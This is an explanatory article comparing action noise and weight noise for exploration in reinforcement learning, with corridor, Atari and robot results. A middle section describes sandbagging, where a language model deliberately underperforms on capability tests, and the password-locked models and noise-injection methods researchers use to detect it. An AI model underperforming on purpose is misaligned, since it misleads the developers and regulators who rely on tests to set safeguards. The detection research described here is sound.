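# Action noise and weight noise in reinforcement learning, and weight noise as a test for hidden capabilities

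## Policies, exploration and hidden capabilities

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts itself to make high-scoring behaviour more common. It learns only from behaviour that a person or program has already tried, so researchers add randomness to produce new behaviour. Most methods randomise individual actions. A less common method adds random numbers to the weights, which are the numerical parameters of the neural network that chooses the actions. More recently, researchers have added random numbers to the weights of fully trained language models to test whether the models can do more than their test scores suggest.

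### States, actions, rewards and policies

At each step the learner is in a state, which is whatever it can observe of its situation, such as the pieces on a board, the pixels of a video game or the joint angles of a robot. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the learner receives a reward, which is a single number. The policy is the rule that maps states to actions. In modern work it is a neural network with weights θ, written π_θ, and it outputs either one action or a probability for each possible action. A rollout, which many papers call an episode or trajectory, is one complete run of the policy from the first state to the last. Training looks for weights that maximize the average total reward of a rollout, often with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones.

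A learner that always takes the action it currently rates best may never discover a better one. Suppose a noughts-and-crosses program opens in a corner, wins half its games, and therefore opens in a corner from then on. It never finds out whether the centre is better. *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (Plappert, Houthooft and colleagues, 2017) describes the purpose of exploration as keeping behaviour from settling too early on a local optimum, a way of acting that is better than all similar ones but not the best overall. The simplest remedy, called epsilon-greedy, is to take the top-rated action most of the time and a random one with some small probability.

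On-policy methods learn only from rollouts from the current policy, while off-policy methods can also learn from rollouts from other policies, such as an earlier version or a deliberately randomised one.

### The same terms for a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps the terms of reinforcement learning onto this process, which they fit closely.

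| Term | In a video game | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | what is on the screen | the prompt plus the text so far |
| Action | a button press | the next token |
| Next state | whatever the game does, chance included | the old text with the new token at the end |
| Reward | points during play | usually zero until the end, then for instance 1 for a correct final answer |
| Policy | the network that turns screens into button presses | the language model itself |
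| Rollout | one game | one complete answer |

A game may deal cards or move enemies at random, but adding a token to a text is deterministic. As Yang and colleagues point out, all the randomness therefore comes from the policy, which is how the model picks its next token.

By default that randomness comes from temperature sampling. For every token v in its vocabulary the network computes a score z_v, and the probability of choosing v is

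P(v) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ),

where τ is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A low τ concentrates the probability on the favourite and a high τ spreads it out. Take an invented case with just two candidate tokens, A with score 2 and B with score 1. At τ = 1 the model picks A 73% of the time and B 27%. At τ = 0.5 the split is 88 to 12, and at τ = 2 it is 62 to 38. Raising the temperature further brings the two closer to even, but B never overtakes A.

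### Two places for the noise

For a policy whose actions are numbers, such as the force on a robot's joint, action noise means

a_t = π_θ(s_t) + ε_t, with a fresh ε_t ~ N(0, σ²I) at every step t.

The network computes its preferred action for the state s_t, and a random number lands on top of it. N(0, σ²I) stands for independent draws from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the noise scale. Weight noise puts the random numbers inside the network instead:

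θ' = θ + ε, with one draw of ε ~ N(0, σ²I) per rollout, and then a_t = π_θ'(s_t) at every step.

Plappert and colleagues point out that if the learner meets the same state twice in one rollout, action noise will almost certainly give it two different actions, while weight noise will give it the same action both times. That action may well be one the original policy would never have taken, but the altered policy repeats it consistently, which should matter most when a reward is many steps away. The two noise scales are also hard to compare, because σ in the first formula directly sets the size of the noise on the action, while the effect of σ in the second depends on how sensitive the network is to changes in its weights, which can change during training.

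The first formula does not carry over literally to language models, because you cannot add a number to a word. Temperature sampling takes its place. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise*, class it as action noise because the model makes a separate random draw at each token, typically uncorrelated with earlier draws. The second formula carries over unchanged. Bai and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and hold it fixed for the whole answer. The model still samples tokens at some temperature, so both kinds of noise are present, and only the altered probabilities for each context stay fixed. The guarantee about repeated states also becomes looser, because the text grows with each token and the model never meets exactly the same state twice within one answer. Consistency can then only mean that the noise shifts the probabilities in similar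 ways in similar contexts. Experiments are needed to show whether random noise produces useful shifts of this kind.

In the usual setup, weight noise also makes learning off-policy, because the noisy policy π_θ' produces the rollouts while the training step updates the clean weights θ.

Weight noise can change the order of the candidates, which temperature cannot do. This is the main argument for weight noise in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych, 2026). (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly mathematics and code.) In the two-token example, a small change to the weights might move the scores from 2 and 1 to 1.2 and 1.5. At τ = 1 the model then picks B 57% of the time. With the old scores, it would pick B less than half the time at any temperature. High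 temperatures also have a drawback in a real vocabulary, where they move probability from the most likely tokens to unlikely ones, including thousands that make no sense in context.

The limit applies to each choice of token and only loosely to whole answers. At any single step, the less likely of two tokens stays less likely as the temperature changes. The order of two complete answers can still change, because each answer passes through different intermediate states with different alternative tokens.

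### What a low score can mean

A test score measures what a model produced under one prompt and one set of weights, not what it could have produced. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the ability. In the paper's example of translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator but could not include a dictionary. If a suitable prompt exists but the tester does not know it, the capability is hidden from that tester. A developer may know the prompt while an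 outside auditor does not.

Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this account makes it hard to show that a model lacks a capability, since the right prompt may not have been found yet. The account also covers only prompts, so it leaves out abilities that a change to the weights might reveal. For work on weight noise, it is better to define a hidden capability more loosely, as an ability that the weights support but that default prompting and standard tests do not show. "Support" is vague here, because enough changes to the weights could give a network almost any ability.

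A model that does badly on a test may lack the ability, or it may have the ability but the test may have elicited it poorly. Elicitation means trying to bring out a model's best performance. A confusing format can be enough to hide an ability. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Nobody intended this behavior, and a better prompt fixes it.

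The remaining possibility is that the model underperforms by design, which researchers call sandbagging. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) distinguishes sandbagging from ordinary failure and from refusal on safety grounds. It also separates sandbagging that a developer builds in from sandbagging that emerges from what the model has learned. Greenblatt and colleagues compare the developer's version to Volkswagen hiding the high emissions of its cars. Sandbagging matters because developers and governments use capability tests to decide how much protection a model needs before release, and an ability withheld during testing is still in the weights after release.

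These causes usually look the same from the score alone, but a score below chance is a partial exception. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows this test from clinical psychology, where examiners use it to detect feigned memory loss. On 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a person who doesn't know the answers will get about 25 right, give or take 4 or 5. A score of 5 is more than four standard deviations below that, and is very hard to get without knowing the correct answers and avoiding them. But a model can underperform without avoiding the correct answers. When told to underperform, the small language models in the same study shifted towards particular answer positions instead. A model that imitates a weaker one would also not be expected to score below chance.

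### Why researchers lock models with a password

To judge an elicitation method, researchers need models whose true ability they already know. Natural cases are scarce. They are also ambiguous, because when further training raises an ordinary model's score, researchers often can't tell whether the training uncovered an existing ability or taught a new one.

Greenblatt and colleagues get around this by building the hidden capability in. They train a single model to give a strong policy's answers when the prompt contains a set phrase, the password, and a weak policy's answers to similar prompts without it. For programming tasks, the locked model was a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder, and the weak answers came from Pythia-1B, a much smaller model. They first trained Pythia-1B to imitate the strong policy's answers, because otherwise it often made no meaningful attempt at the task.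 The finished model writes good code when the prompt contains the password and poor code otherwise.

The password contains no hint about how to solve the problem, so the good answers must come from the weights. The experimenter can therefore measure the model's score with and without the password. An elicitation method, which has no access to the password, will usually score somewhere between the two, and it is judged by how much of the gap it closes. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, also uses locked models, because the password lets researchers confirm that a model is underperforming and has not simply lost the ability. The study distinguishes elicitation, which only has to raise performance, from detection, which must identify underperforming models without falsely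 flagging honest ones.

Locked models are only stand-ins, though, because someone trained them directly to underperform. Taylor and colleagues warn that their hidden capabilities may be easier to reveal than those of models that sandbag because of goals they acquired in training or through reasoning during the test. Success on a locked model is therefore encouraging but limited evidence that a method would work on the harder cases.

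### What sampling cannot reach

Reinforcement learning can elicit a locked ability by sampling many answers and rewarding the good ones. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the process may never find a good answer to reward. Venkatkrishna and colleagues describe the same obstacle in ordinary training, where the model learns only from its own rollouts and a high-reward answer may be too improbable to appear among them.

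If the current policy produces a correct answer with a probability of one in a million, 1,000 samples have about a 0.1% chance of including one, and an even chance requires roughly 693,000 samples. The ability will seem to be missing to a tester who draws 1,000 samples and finds no correct answer, and a training run that draws 1,000 will almost always get no reward to learn from.

Such a small number can arise easily. Suppose an answer depends on twenty choices between two tokens, and the policy slightly disfavours the right token each time. Raising the temperature can at most bring each choice to even odds, so the chance of sampling all twenty right tokens is at most about one in a million.

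Changing the weights produces a different policy, which assigns its own probabilities to tokens. If the new policy put 0.7 on the right token at each of the twenty choices, it would produce the whole answer about once in 1,250 samples. At 0.3, it would do so about once in 29 billion. Random noise contains no information about which tokens are right, so it isn't guaranteed to make them more likely. Still, *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that weight noise recovered performance in several models that were underperforming on purpose. In both training and testing, the usefulness of weight noise depends on how often a random change gives the missing answer a noticeable probability, and on how much of what the old policy got right is lost.

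## A corridor with one distant reward

The difference between the two kinds of noise is easiest to see in a corridor. Plappert and colleagues tested weight noise in one that *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) introduced. The corridor is a row of N states. The agent starts in the second state from the left and moves one state left or right at each step. The leftmost state gives a reward of 0.001, the rightmost gives 1, and the others give none. The small reward is one step from the start and the large one is N − 2 steps away, so an agent that learns from whatever reward it finds first will learn to go left.

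In the original version, each rollout lasts N + 9 steps. An agent that walks straight to the right end has steps left over and can collect the reward there repeatedly, for a total of up to 10 according to Osband and colleagues. Plappert and colleagues followed this setup as closely as they could.

### Three ways of exploring the corridor

Plappert and colleagues compared three variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates how much reward will follow each available action. Without exploration, a DQN takes the action with the highest estimate.

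The variant with action noise was epsilon-greedy. Its moves were all random at first, and the random share fell to 10% over the first 100 rollouts. The second variant was bootstrapped DQN, which Osband and colleagues had designed the corridor to test. Its network has several output branches, called heads. Each head learns from a different random part of the experience, so their estimates differ for actions the agent has rarely tried. The agent picks one head at the start of a rollout and follows it until the end. Plappert and colleagues gave it 20 heads. Their own variant had a single head and used weight noise.

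They trained every variant three times at each corridor length, using different random seeds. After each training rollout they ran the agent once with exploration switched off, and counted the corridor as solved when 100 of these test runs in a row earned the maximum reward. They stopped training after 2,000 rollouts if the corridor was still unsolved. Epsilon-greedy failed completely once the corridor was moderately long. Weight noise did much better and also beat bootstrapped DQN, which needs more computation.

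Three runs per corridor length is a small sample, and the lead over bootstrapped DQN is less certain than the failure of epsilon-greedy. *Provable and Practical* (2023) repeated the corridor test with 20 seeds and 100,000 training steps per run. For weight noise it used Noisy-Net, a 2017 method closely related to Plappert and colleagues'. The scores of both Noisy-Net and bootstrapped DQN dropped quickly as the corridor grew, while those of the paper's own method held up. This doesn't refute the 2017 result, since the noise method and the training budget were different, but it is a reason not to expect weight noise to keep working however long the corridor gets. Epsilon-greedy's failure is much less surprising, because simple arithmetic predicts it.

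### Why random moves do not reach the end

None of these papers contains the following calculation. With N = 20, a rollout has 29 steps and the agent must get 18 states to the right of its start. Suppose it chooses each move by flipping a fair coin and, for now, that there is no wall at the left end.

To finish more than 18 states to the right, the agent needs at least 24 moves right and at most 5 left. Of the 2^29 sequences of moves (about 537 million), 146,596 meet this condition. An equal number reach the target but finish to its left, because once the agent reaches the target it is equally likely to finish on either side, and it can't finish exactly on the target after an odd number of steps. That makes 293,192 successful sequences, or about one rollout in 1,800. For N = 50, with 59 steps, the same calculation gives about one rollout in 5 × 10^10.

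The wall changes the chance only slightly. If moving left from the leftmost state leaves the agent in place, the chance for N = 20 rises to about one in 1,650. *Variational Deep Q Network* (2017) describes the same corridor with ends that trap the agent, which makes the chance about one in 2,300.

Epsilon-greedy usually does worse than these figures because it makes fully random moves only at the beginning. Even if its first 100 rollouts were all fully random, it would have about a 5% chance of finding the large reward at N = 20. By then it has almost certainly found the small reward and learned to prefer going left. With 10% random moves, half of them to the right, it goes right one step in twenty and has practically no chance of getting 18 states ahead. It could still find the large reward if the untrained network happened to prefer right in every state, but that success would come from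 the network's initial weights rather than the random moves.

The simplest possible policy replaces the network with a single weight w, and moves right in every state if w is positive and left in every state if w is negative. If w starts at zero, half of all noise draws make it positive, and each of those draws takes the agent straight to the far end. If the agent has already learned to go left and w has dropped to −2σ, where σ is the noise scale, a draw still sends the agent right about once in 44 rollouts. Both rates are the same whether the corridor has 20 states or 2,000.

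### The same action in the same state

The general idea is older than deep reinforcement learning. Rückstieß, Felder and Schmidhuber described it in *State-Dependent Exploration for Policy Gradient Methods* (2008). They add an offset to each action, but they compute the offset from the state:

a_t = f(s_t; θ) + g(s_t; θ_g), with θ_g drawn once per rollout.

Here f is the ordinary controller and g is a second function with random parameters θ_g. Because θ_g stays fixed during a rollout, the agent gets the same offset each time it returns to the same state. If g is smooth, similar states also get similar offsets. When f and g are both linear, with matrices Θ and Θ_g, their sum is Θs + Θ_g s = (Θ + Θ_g)s, so adding g is the same as adding noise to the controller's weights. Weight noise in a linear policy is therefore a special case of state-dependent exploration.

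Rückstieß and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to leave a labyrinth in a set time and learns only at the end whether it succeeded. If it normally drives straight ahead and adds a random jolt to each movement, it may get out, but it can't tell which jolts helped. With a state-dependent offset, it might follow a rule such as veering slightly left whenever there is a wall ahead, which it can keep using if it gets out in time.

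This benefit should grow with the length of the rollout, because noise that changes at every step makes it harder to trace a good result to its cause. In one test, the agent had to move a number towards zero while the environment added noise. Rückstieß and colleagues changed only whether θ_g was redrawn at each step or once per rollout (state-dependent noise). With 5 steps per rollout, training took 9,450 rollouts with step-by-step noise and 3,350 with state-dependent noise, a factor of 2.8. With 60 steps, it took 8,050 and 500 rollouts, a factor of 16.

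They also trained a simulated robot hand to catch a ball, 100 times with each kind of noise. State-dependent noise produced 68 controllers that caught the ball well, compared with 7 for step-by-step noise. With a more advanced learning algorithm, state-dependent noise still led to more catches overall but to slightly fewer good ones. Many of those runs learned to catch the ball and then lost the skill as exploration continued.

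### Noise that only remembers the last step

Action noise doesn't have to be independent from one step to the next. In robot control the usual alternative to independent Gaussian noise is Ornstein-Uhlenbeck noise, which drifts. *DEP-RL* (2022) gives the update rule for the drifting kind, here with κ for the strength of the pull towards the mean:

x_{t+1} = x_t + κ(μ − x_t)Δt + σω_t.

The agent adds x_t to its action at step t. For the next step, x_t moves slightly towards the mean μ, and a new random number ω_t shifts it. According to *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), one widely used implementation sets κ = 0.15, Δt = 0.01 and μ = 0. With those values, 99.85% of the noise carries over each step, and it takes about 460 steps for half of it to fade. A robot with this noise will tend to move in one direction for a long time, which helps it get down a corridor.

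But the rule does not use the state s_t. Suppose a robot arm reaches a certain position at step 10, when the noise is +0.3, and returns to it at step 900, when the noise has drifted to −0.1. The arm will act differently the second time, though its situation is the same. At step 11 it is in a different position, where a push of +0.3 may be harmful, but it gets almost the same push. With weight noise, the offset would be the same at steps 10 and 900 and could be different at step 11. Plappert and colleagues also point out that correlated action noise is as independent of the state as uncorrelated noise.

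A similar confusion arises with algorithms that learn to add more noise in some states than in others but still draw new noise at every step. *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns against mistaking this for state-dependent exploration, since the agent can still act differently each time it returns to a state.

The corridor can't show whether dependence on the state matters, because always going right solves it. An agent that flipped one coin at the start of each rollout and then always moved in the chosen direction would reach the far end half the time, just like the policy with one weight, although its randomness is entirely in the actions. *Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) uses a milder version of this idea, in which a random choice can commit the agent to a course of action for several steps. *Colored Noise in PPO* (2023) makes action noise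 partly correlated over time and recommends a setting between fully independent and strongly drifting noise. The corridor results are good evidence for noise that persists. Osband and colleagues had already found this with their own method, bootstrapped DQN, which could no longer solve long corridors when it picked a new head at every step. But the corridor doesn't settle whether the noise should be in the weights.

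### When each state needs its own answer

Suppose that the left button moves the agent towards the large reward in some states and the right button does in others, with no pattern. Suppose also that the policy has a separate weight for each state, and that the sign of this weight decides which button the agent presses there. Adding random noise to weights that start at zero is then the same as flipping one coin per state. For N = 20 the agent has to cross 18 states, so all 18 weights must get the correct sign, which has a probability of 1 in 262,144.

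That is much worse than random moves, which succeed about once in 1,800 rollouts. An agent with action noise can recover from a mistake because it chooses at random again when it returns to the state where it went wrong. An agent with weight noise makes the same mistake every time it returns, so it spends the rest of the rollout moving between two states. Its consistency helped in the original corridor, but here it keeps the agent from reaching the reward.

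Real networks fall between having one weight for all states and a separate weight for each. Plappert and colleagues gave the network the agent's position as a row of N digits. In state 5 the first five digits are ones and the rest are zeros, and in state 6 the first six are ones. Neighbouring states differ in only one digit, so a network will tend to treat them alike.

A simple linear policy shows how much this helps. It gives each digit a weight, adds up the weights of the digits that are ones, and moves right if the total is positive. The total in state 6 is the total in state 5 plus one more weight, so a draw that gives a large positive total in one state will probably give a positive total in the next. If the weights are independent Gaussian draws with mean zero, the probability that the total is positive in all of the first n states is C(2n, n)/4^n, by a standard result about random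 walks, where C(2n, n) is the number of ways to choose n items from 2n. With n = N − 1, that is about one in 8 for N = 20 and one in 12 for N = 50. The agent starts in state 2 and can reach the far end whatever the total in state 1 is, so its actual chances are somewhat better, about one in 6 for N = 20 and one in 10 for N = 50.

The table compares the chances that a single rollout reaches the far end before the agent has learned anything. All the figures come from the calculations above, not from experiments.

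| Source of randomness | N = 20 | N = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| A coin flip for every move | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 5 × 10^10 |
| Weight noise, one weight for all states | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Weight noise, overlapping digits, always right is correct | about 1 in 6 | about 1 in 10 |
| Weight noise, a separate weight for each state | 1 in 262,144 | 1 in 3 × 10^14 |

The last three rows have the same noise but differ in how the policy generalises from one state to another, and in whether the task rewards that kind of generalisation. The same issue comes up for language models, which have to make many different choices in a long answer.

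Osband and colleagues have some evidence on this, because they also ran their corridor with an encoding that gives each state its own digit. With that encoding, 2 of 10 runs of bootstrapped DQN failed to learn the best policy within 2,000 rollouts. They describe the difference between the encodings as relatively small. A small difference is not surprising, because all states share the neural network's later layers, so even with separate digits the network is far from having a separate policy for each state.

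### What learning between rollouts adds

The counter-example concerns a single draw of weights. A learning agent also remembers earlier rollouts, which can help it find the reward. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) analyses a task of this kind called deep-sea exploration. A diver starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right each time. A chest in the bottom right corner contains either treasure worth 1 or a bomb worth −1. Each move to the right along the diagonal carries a small penalty. Which of the two actions means "right" is set at random in each cell, and the diver doesn't know it in advance. Always choosing the same action solves the corridor but will almost never work here. The task is still in use, for example among the exploration tests in *Space-sampled Value Decay* (Störck,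 Hartmann and colleagues, 2026).

Random moves reach the chest with probability (1/2)^N, which for N = 50 means about one rollout in 10^15. A diver who remembers what each action did, and goes right wherever she knows how, needs at most N rollouts, because each one teaches her the correct action in at least one more cell on the diagonal. But she needs a reason to keep going right despite the penalty. Osband and colleagues propose that before each rollout she draw a random guess about the chest's value, consistent with what she has seen so far, and act on it until the rollout ends. About half the time she guesses that the chest holds treasure and goes as far towards it as she can, so she can expect to learn the best policy within 2N rollouts.

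Here the random draw only gives the agent a reason to go right, and the individual moves come from memory. The 2016 paper explains bootstrapped DQN in a similar way. One head only needs to overrate the untried action at the furthest point the agent has reached, because training then passes this overestimate back, state by state, to the start. No head has to prefer "right" in every state from the outset, which would be exponentially unlikely in a long corridor. A DQN with weight noise also learns between rollouts, so it can build up a long sequence of correct moves that no single draw would have produced. How well this works depends on the method. *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) reports that two standard learners without this kind of far-sighted exploration solved a neural-network version of deep-sea only up to a depth of about 14. Bootstrapped DQN reached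 about 50, and the paper's own method reached 100.

Plappert and colleagues acknowledge that their corridor is an extremely simple case because going right is always correct. They expect weight noise to work less well where the best action depends on the state, since random weight changes are less likely to produce such behaviour. After also testing weight noise on Atari games and simulated robots, they conclude that its benefits have to be checked for each task.

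## The 2017 tests on Atari games and simulated robots

The network that learned the corridor had two hidden layers of 16 units each. For Atari games, Plappert and colleagues used the standard DQN network, which has three layers of image filters followed by a layer of 512 units, with more than a million weights in total. Adding random numbers to that many weights could easily produce a policy that presses buttons senselessly, so much of the 2017 method is for choosing how large the noise should be.

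### Choosing the size of the noise

The method draws new weight noise at the start of each rollout, with the same σ for every weight it perturbs. In an ordinary network a single σ would work badly, because a change of 0.05 might barely affect one layer and severely disrupt another. Plappert and colleagues therefore add layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a common average and spread before passing them to the next layer, so that one σ can work for all the perturbed layers.

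The right σ still depends on the network. In a linear policy, the action is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights, so noise of size σ on every weight shifts the action by a random amount with standard deviation

σ√(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_d²),

where s_1 to s_d are the inputs. If there is one input and it equals 1, the action noise is σ. With 17 inputs that all equal 1, it is 4.1σ. Deep networks have no such simple formula, so Plappert and colleagues measure what the noise does to the actions and adjust σ accordingly.

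For simulated robots they used DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an off-policy algorithm that trains one network to output numerical actions and a second to estimate how much reward those actions will bring. They run the clean policy π and the noisy policy π̃ on a batch of recorded states and compute the typical difference between their actions:

d(π, π̃) = √( (1/N) Σ_i E_s[(π(s)_i − π̃(s)_i)²] ).

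N is the number of values in an action, for instance one per motor, and E_s is the average over the recorded states. Gaussian action noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 would give d = 0.2, so setting a target of δ = 0.2 makes the weight noise comparable to it. The rule for adjusting σ is

σ_new = ασ if d ≤ δ, and σ/α otherwise, with α = 1.01.

Here is one round with invented numbers. The robot has one motor, σ is 0.05 and the target δ is 0.2. In four recorded states, the clean policy outputs 0.50, −0.20, 0.10 and 0.80, while the noisy policy outputs 0.62, −0.05, −0.05 and 0.71. The differences are 0.12, 0.15, −0.15 and −0.09. Their mean square is about 0.017, so d is about 0.13. This is below the target, so σ rises to 0.0505. If d grows in proportion to σ, it will pass the target after 44 rounds, when σ is about 0.077, and σ will then stay near that value.

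A DQN needs a different measure because it outputs an estimated value for each button. If the noise raised every estimate by 5, the estimates would look very different but the agent would press the same buttons. Plappert and colleagues therefore turn the outputs into probabilities, using the temperature formula with τ = 1, and compare them by their Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π‖π̃) = Σ_a π(a) ln(π(a)/π̃(a)).

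This is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree, and it grows as the noisy policy gives less probability to the buttons that the clean policy favours. For the target they use the divergence between a policy that always takes the top-rated action and an epsilon-greedy one:

δ = −ln(1 − ε + ε/|A|),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With four buttons and ε = 0.1, δ is 0.078.

This makes the two kinds of noise similar in size, so the comparison is much fairer than it would be with a hand-picked σ. The match is only approximate because the agent takes the action with the highest probability. When two actions are almost tied, a tiny change in the probabilities can change which one it takes, so two agents with the same KL divergence can deviate from the clean policy's actions at different rates.

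### Learning from noisy rollouts

With an off-policy algorithm, very little else has to change. The program records the state, action, reward and next state at each step of a noisy rollout, and trains the clean network on these records. The clean network can learn from them because each record contains the result of taking a particular action in a particular state, which is useful regardless of which policy chose the action.

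On-policy algorithms need more care, because they assume that the policy being trained produced the data. Plappert and colleagues deal with this by treating the weights themselves as a random draw, θ = φ + σε, and training the mean φ. After N noisy rollouts, the estimated direction of improvement is

(1/N) Σ_i Σ_t ∇_φ ln π(a_t | s_t; φ + σε_i) R_t,

where ε_i is the noise in rollout i and R_t is the reward from step t onwards. Each term is the change in φ that would make the recorded action more likely under the noisy weights that produced it, multiplied by the reward that followed. The program has to remember the noise from each rollout to compute this. Plappert and colleagues used the formula with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), an algorithm that limits how far the policy can move in one update. They also rescaled each noise vector so that the noisy policy stayed close to the clean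 one.

### Twenty-one Atari games

The Atari test compared DQN with weight noise to DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration on 21 games of varying difficulty. Each agent trained on 40 million frames, with three random seeds per game. In the epsilon-greedy agent, the share of random moves fell from 100% to 10% over the first million steps.

Plappert and colleagues gave the weight-noise agent's network a second output branch, trained to predict which action the DQN currently rates highest. They added noise only to this branch, because noise in the value estimates produced less meaningful changes in behaviour. To check that the extra branch was not responsible for any improvement, they ran a two-branch network with epsilon-greedy exploration. They also made 1% of the weight-noise agent's moves random, because a perturbed policy can get stuck, as it did in the corridor where each state needed its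 own answer.

Plappert and colleagues concluded from the learning curves that weight noise often did better than action noise, especially in games where consistent behaviour is rewarded, such as Enduro and Freeway, and did about as well in the rest. Agents with weight noise also usually started learning much sooner. But the curves show how well each agent played with its exploration noise switched on. The epsilon-greedy agent was still making 10% of its moves at random. This may explain some of the gap, because random moves lower the score in games where a single bad move is penalised.

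Plappert and colleagues measured final scores with exploration switched off, and these are less favourable to weight noise. It was ahead in 8 games, behind in 11 and tied at zero in two. In Freeway, one of the two games they single out, weight noise scored 31.5 points and epsilon-greedy scored 32. The count slightly understates how well weight noise did, because its wins were larger than its losses. Seven of the eight wins were by 20% or more, including 1,672.5 points against 1,094 in Enduro and 1,310 against 250 in Frostbite, while six of the eleven losses were by less than 5%. With three seeds per game, many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The scores support a claim that weight noise helps a lot in some games and makes little difference in many others.

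In Montezuma's Revenge, both agents scored zero. The player has to complete a long series of different actions before earning any points. Plappert and colleagues concluded that weight noise does not produce enough exploration for games this hard, and they suggested combining it with methods that reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states.

### A cheetah on its back and a car in a valley

HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner with six motors. Plappert and colleagues trained it for a million steps with DDPG, using no noise, independent Gaussian action noise, drifting Ornstein-Uhlenbeck action noise or weight noise of a comparable size. With the first three, the robot soon settled into flipping onto its back and wriggling forward. The weight-noise agent started the same way, but it kept trying other movements and soon found a better gait. It scored far higher than the agent with drifting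 noise, so making the action noise persist over time was not enough in this case.

But HalfCheetah was an exception. In the other standard robot tasks, weight noise, the alternatives and no noise all did about equally well. These tasks give a reward at every step that guides the robot towards the goal, so a learner hardly needs to explore.

Plappert and colleagues therefore turned to five tasks that give no reward until the robot has made substantial progress. Each rollout lasted 500 steps, and they trained five seeds per method. The results with DDPG were mixed:

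| Task | When the agent gets a reward | Result with DDPG |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDoublePendulum | the pendulum is upright | solved fairly quickly, even without noise |
| SparseCartpoleSwingup | the pole is above a set height | only weight noise succeeded |
| SparseMountainCar | the car has driven up the hill | only weight noise succeeded |
| SparseHalfCheetah | the robot has crossed a set distance | agents found the reward but never learned to get it reliably |
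| SwimmerGather | the swimmer reaches a target, which may carry a penalty | every method failed |

In the two tasks that only weight noise solved, agents with other kinds of noise never reached a rewarded state, so they had nothing to learn from. DDPG failed on SparseHalfCheetah even though it found the reward, so better exploration alone might not have helped there. With TRPO, weight noise made learning much more consistent on the three sparse tasks that Plappert and colleagues report.

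The mountain car shows why weight noise can succeed on such a task. The car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up, so it has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Independent random pushes mostly cancel out, but a car that always pushes in the direction it is already moving will climb a little higher with each swing. In a linear policy whose inputs are the car's position and velocity, a large enough positive weight on velocity produces this behaviour, and a random draw of the weight noise will often supply one. The linear policy is only an illustration, because the policy in the tests was a neural network with two layers of 64 units. Unlike the agent in the corridor, the car has to push left at some times and right at others, but one simple rule still covers both cases.

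Drifting action noise failed here too, but its settings may have caused the failure. With the common settings described in the corridor section, drifting noise takes nearly a whole rollout to lose half its value. If Plappert and colleagues used similar settings, the noise would have pushed the car in one direction for too long. Action noise that changed direction about as often as the car swings might have worked.

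### NoisyNet and learned noise

At about the same time, and independently, Fortunato, Azar and colleagues (2017), in *Noisy Networks for Exploration*, developed a version in which training sets the size of the noise separately for each weight. An ordinary layer computes its output as y = wx + b, where x is the input, w the matrix of weights and b a vector of constants called biases. A NoisyNet layer computes

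y = (μ^w + σ^w ⊙ ε^w)x + μ^b + σ^b ⊙ ε^b,

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The entries of ε^w and ε^b are random numbers with mean zero. The μ's are the usual weights and biases, and the σ's set how much noise each of them gets. Gradient descent trains both. If a weight has μ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, and the draw is ε = −1.2, the network uses 0.38.

If the training loss has slope g with respect to this noisy weight, it also has slope g with respect to μ, and it has slope gε with respect to σ. The update therefore reduces σ when a draw has moved the weight in a direction that increases the loss, and increases σ when a draw has moved it in one that decreases the loss. Because training adjusts σ in this way, nobody has to choose a target like δ.

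A layer with p inputs and q outputs needs pq + q random numbers per draw, which slows training if the network redraws often. For DQN, Fortunato and colleagues use factorised noise instead. They draw one number for each input and one for each output, and compute the noise on the weight that connects input i to output j as

ε_ij = f(ε_i)f(ε_j), with f(x) = sgn(x)√|x|.

With 512 inputs and 18 outputs, this reduces the number of draws from 9,234 to 530, but the noise on different weights is no longer fully independent.

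Fortunato and colleagues tracked the average σ in five games to see whether training would remove the noise. The average fell in the last layer in every game, but in the layer before that it rose in three games and fell in two. One might have expected training to reduce all the σ's to zero, since the best achievable loss never requires noise.

"Noisy Networks for Exploration" tested NoisyNet on 57 Atari games with three learning algorithms: DQN, its variant Dueling, and A3C, an on-policy method. In each, NoisyNet replaced the usual source of exploration. The paper rescaled the scores so that 0 is random play and 100 is a human player's score. Training used three seeds and lasted 200 million frames for DQN and 320 million for A3C.

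| Algorithm | Median score, usual exploration | Median score, NoisyNet |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 83 | 123 |
| Dueling | 132 | 172 |
| A3C | 80 | 94 |

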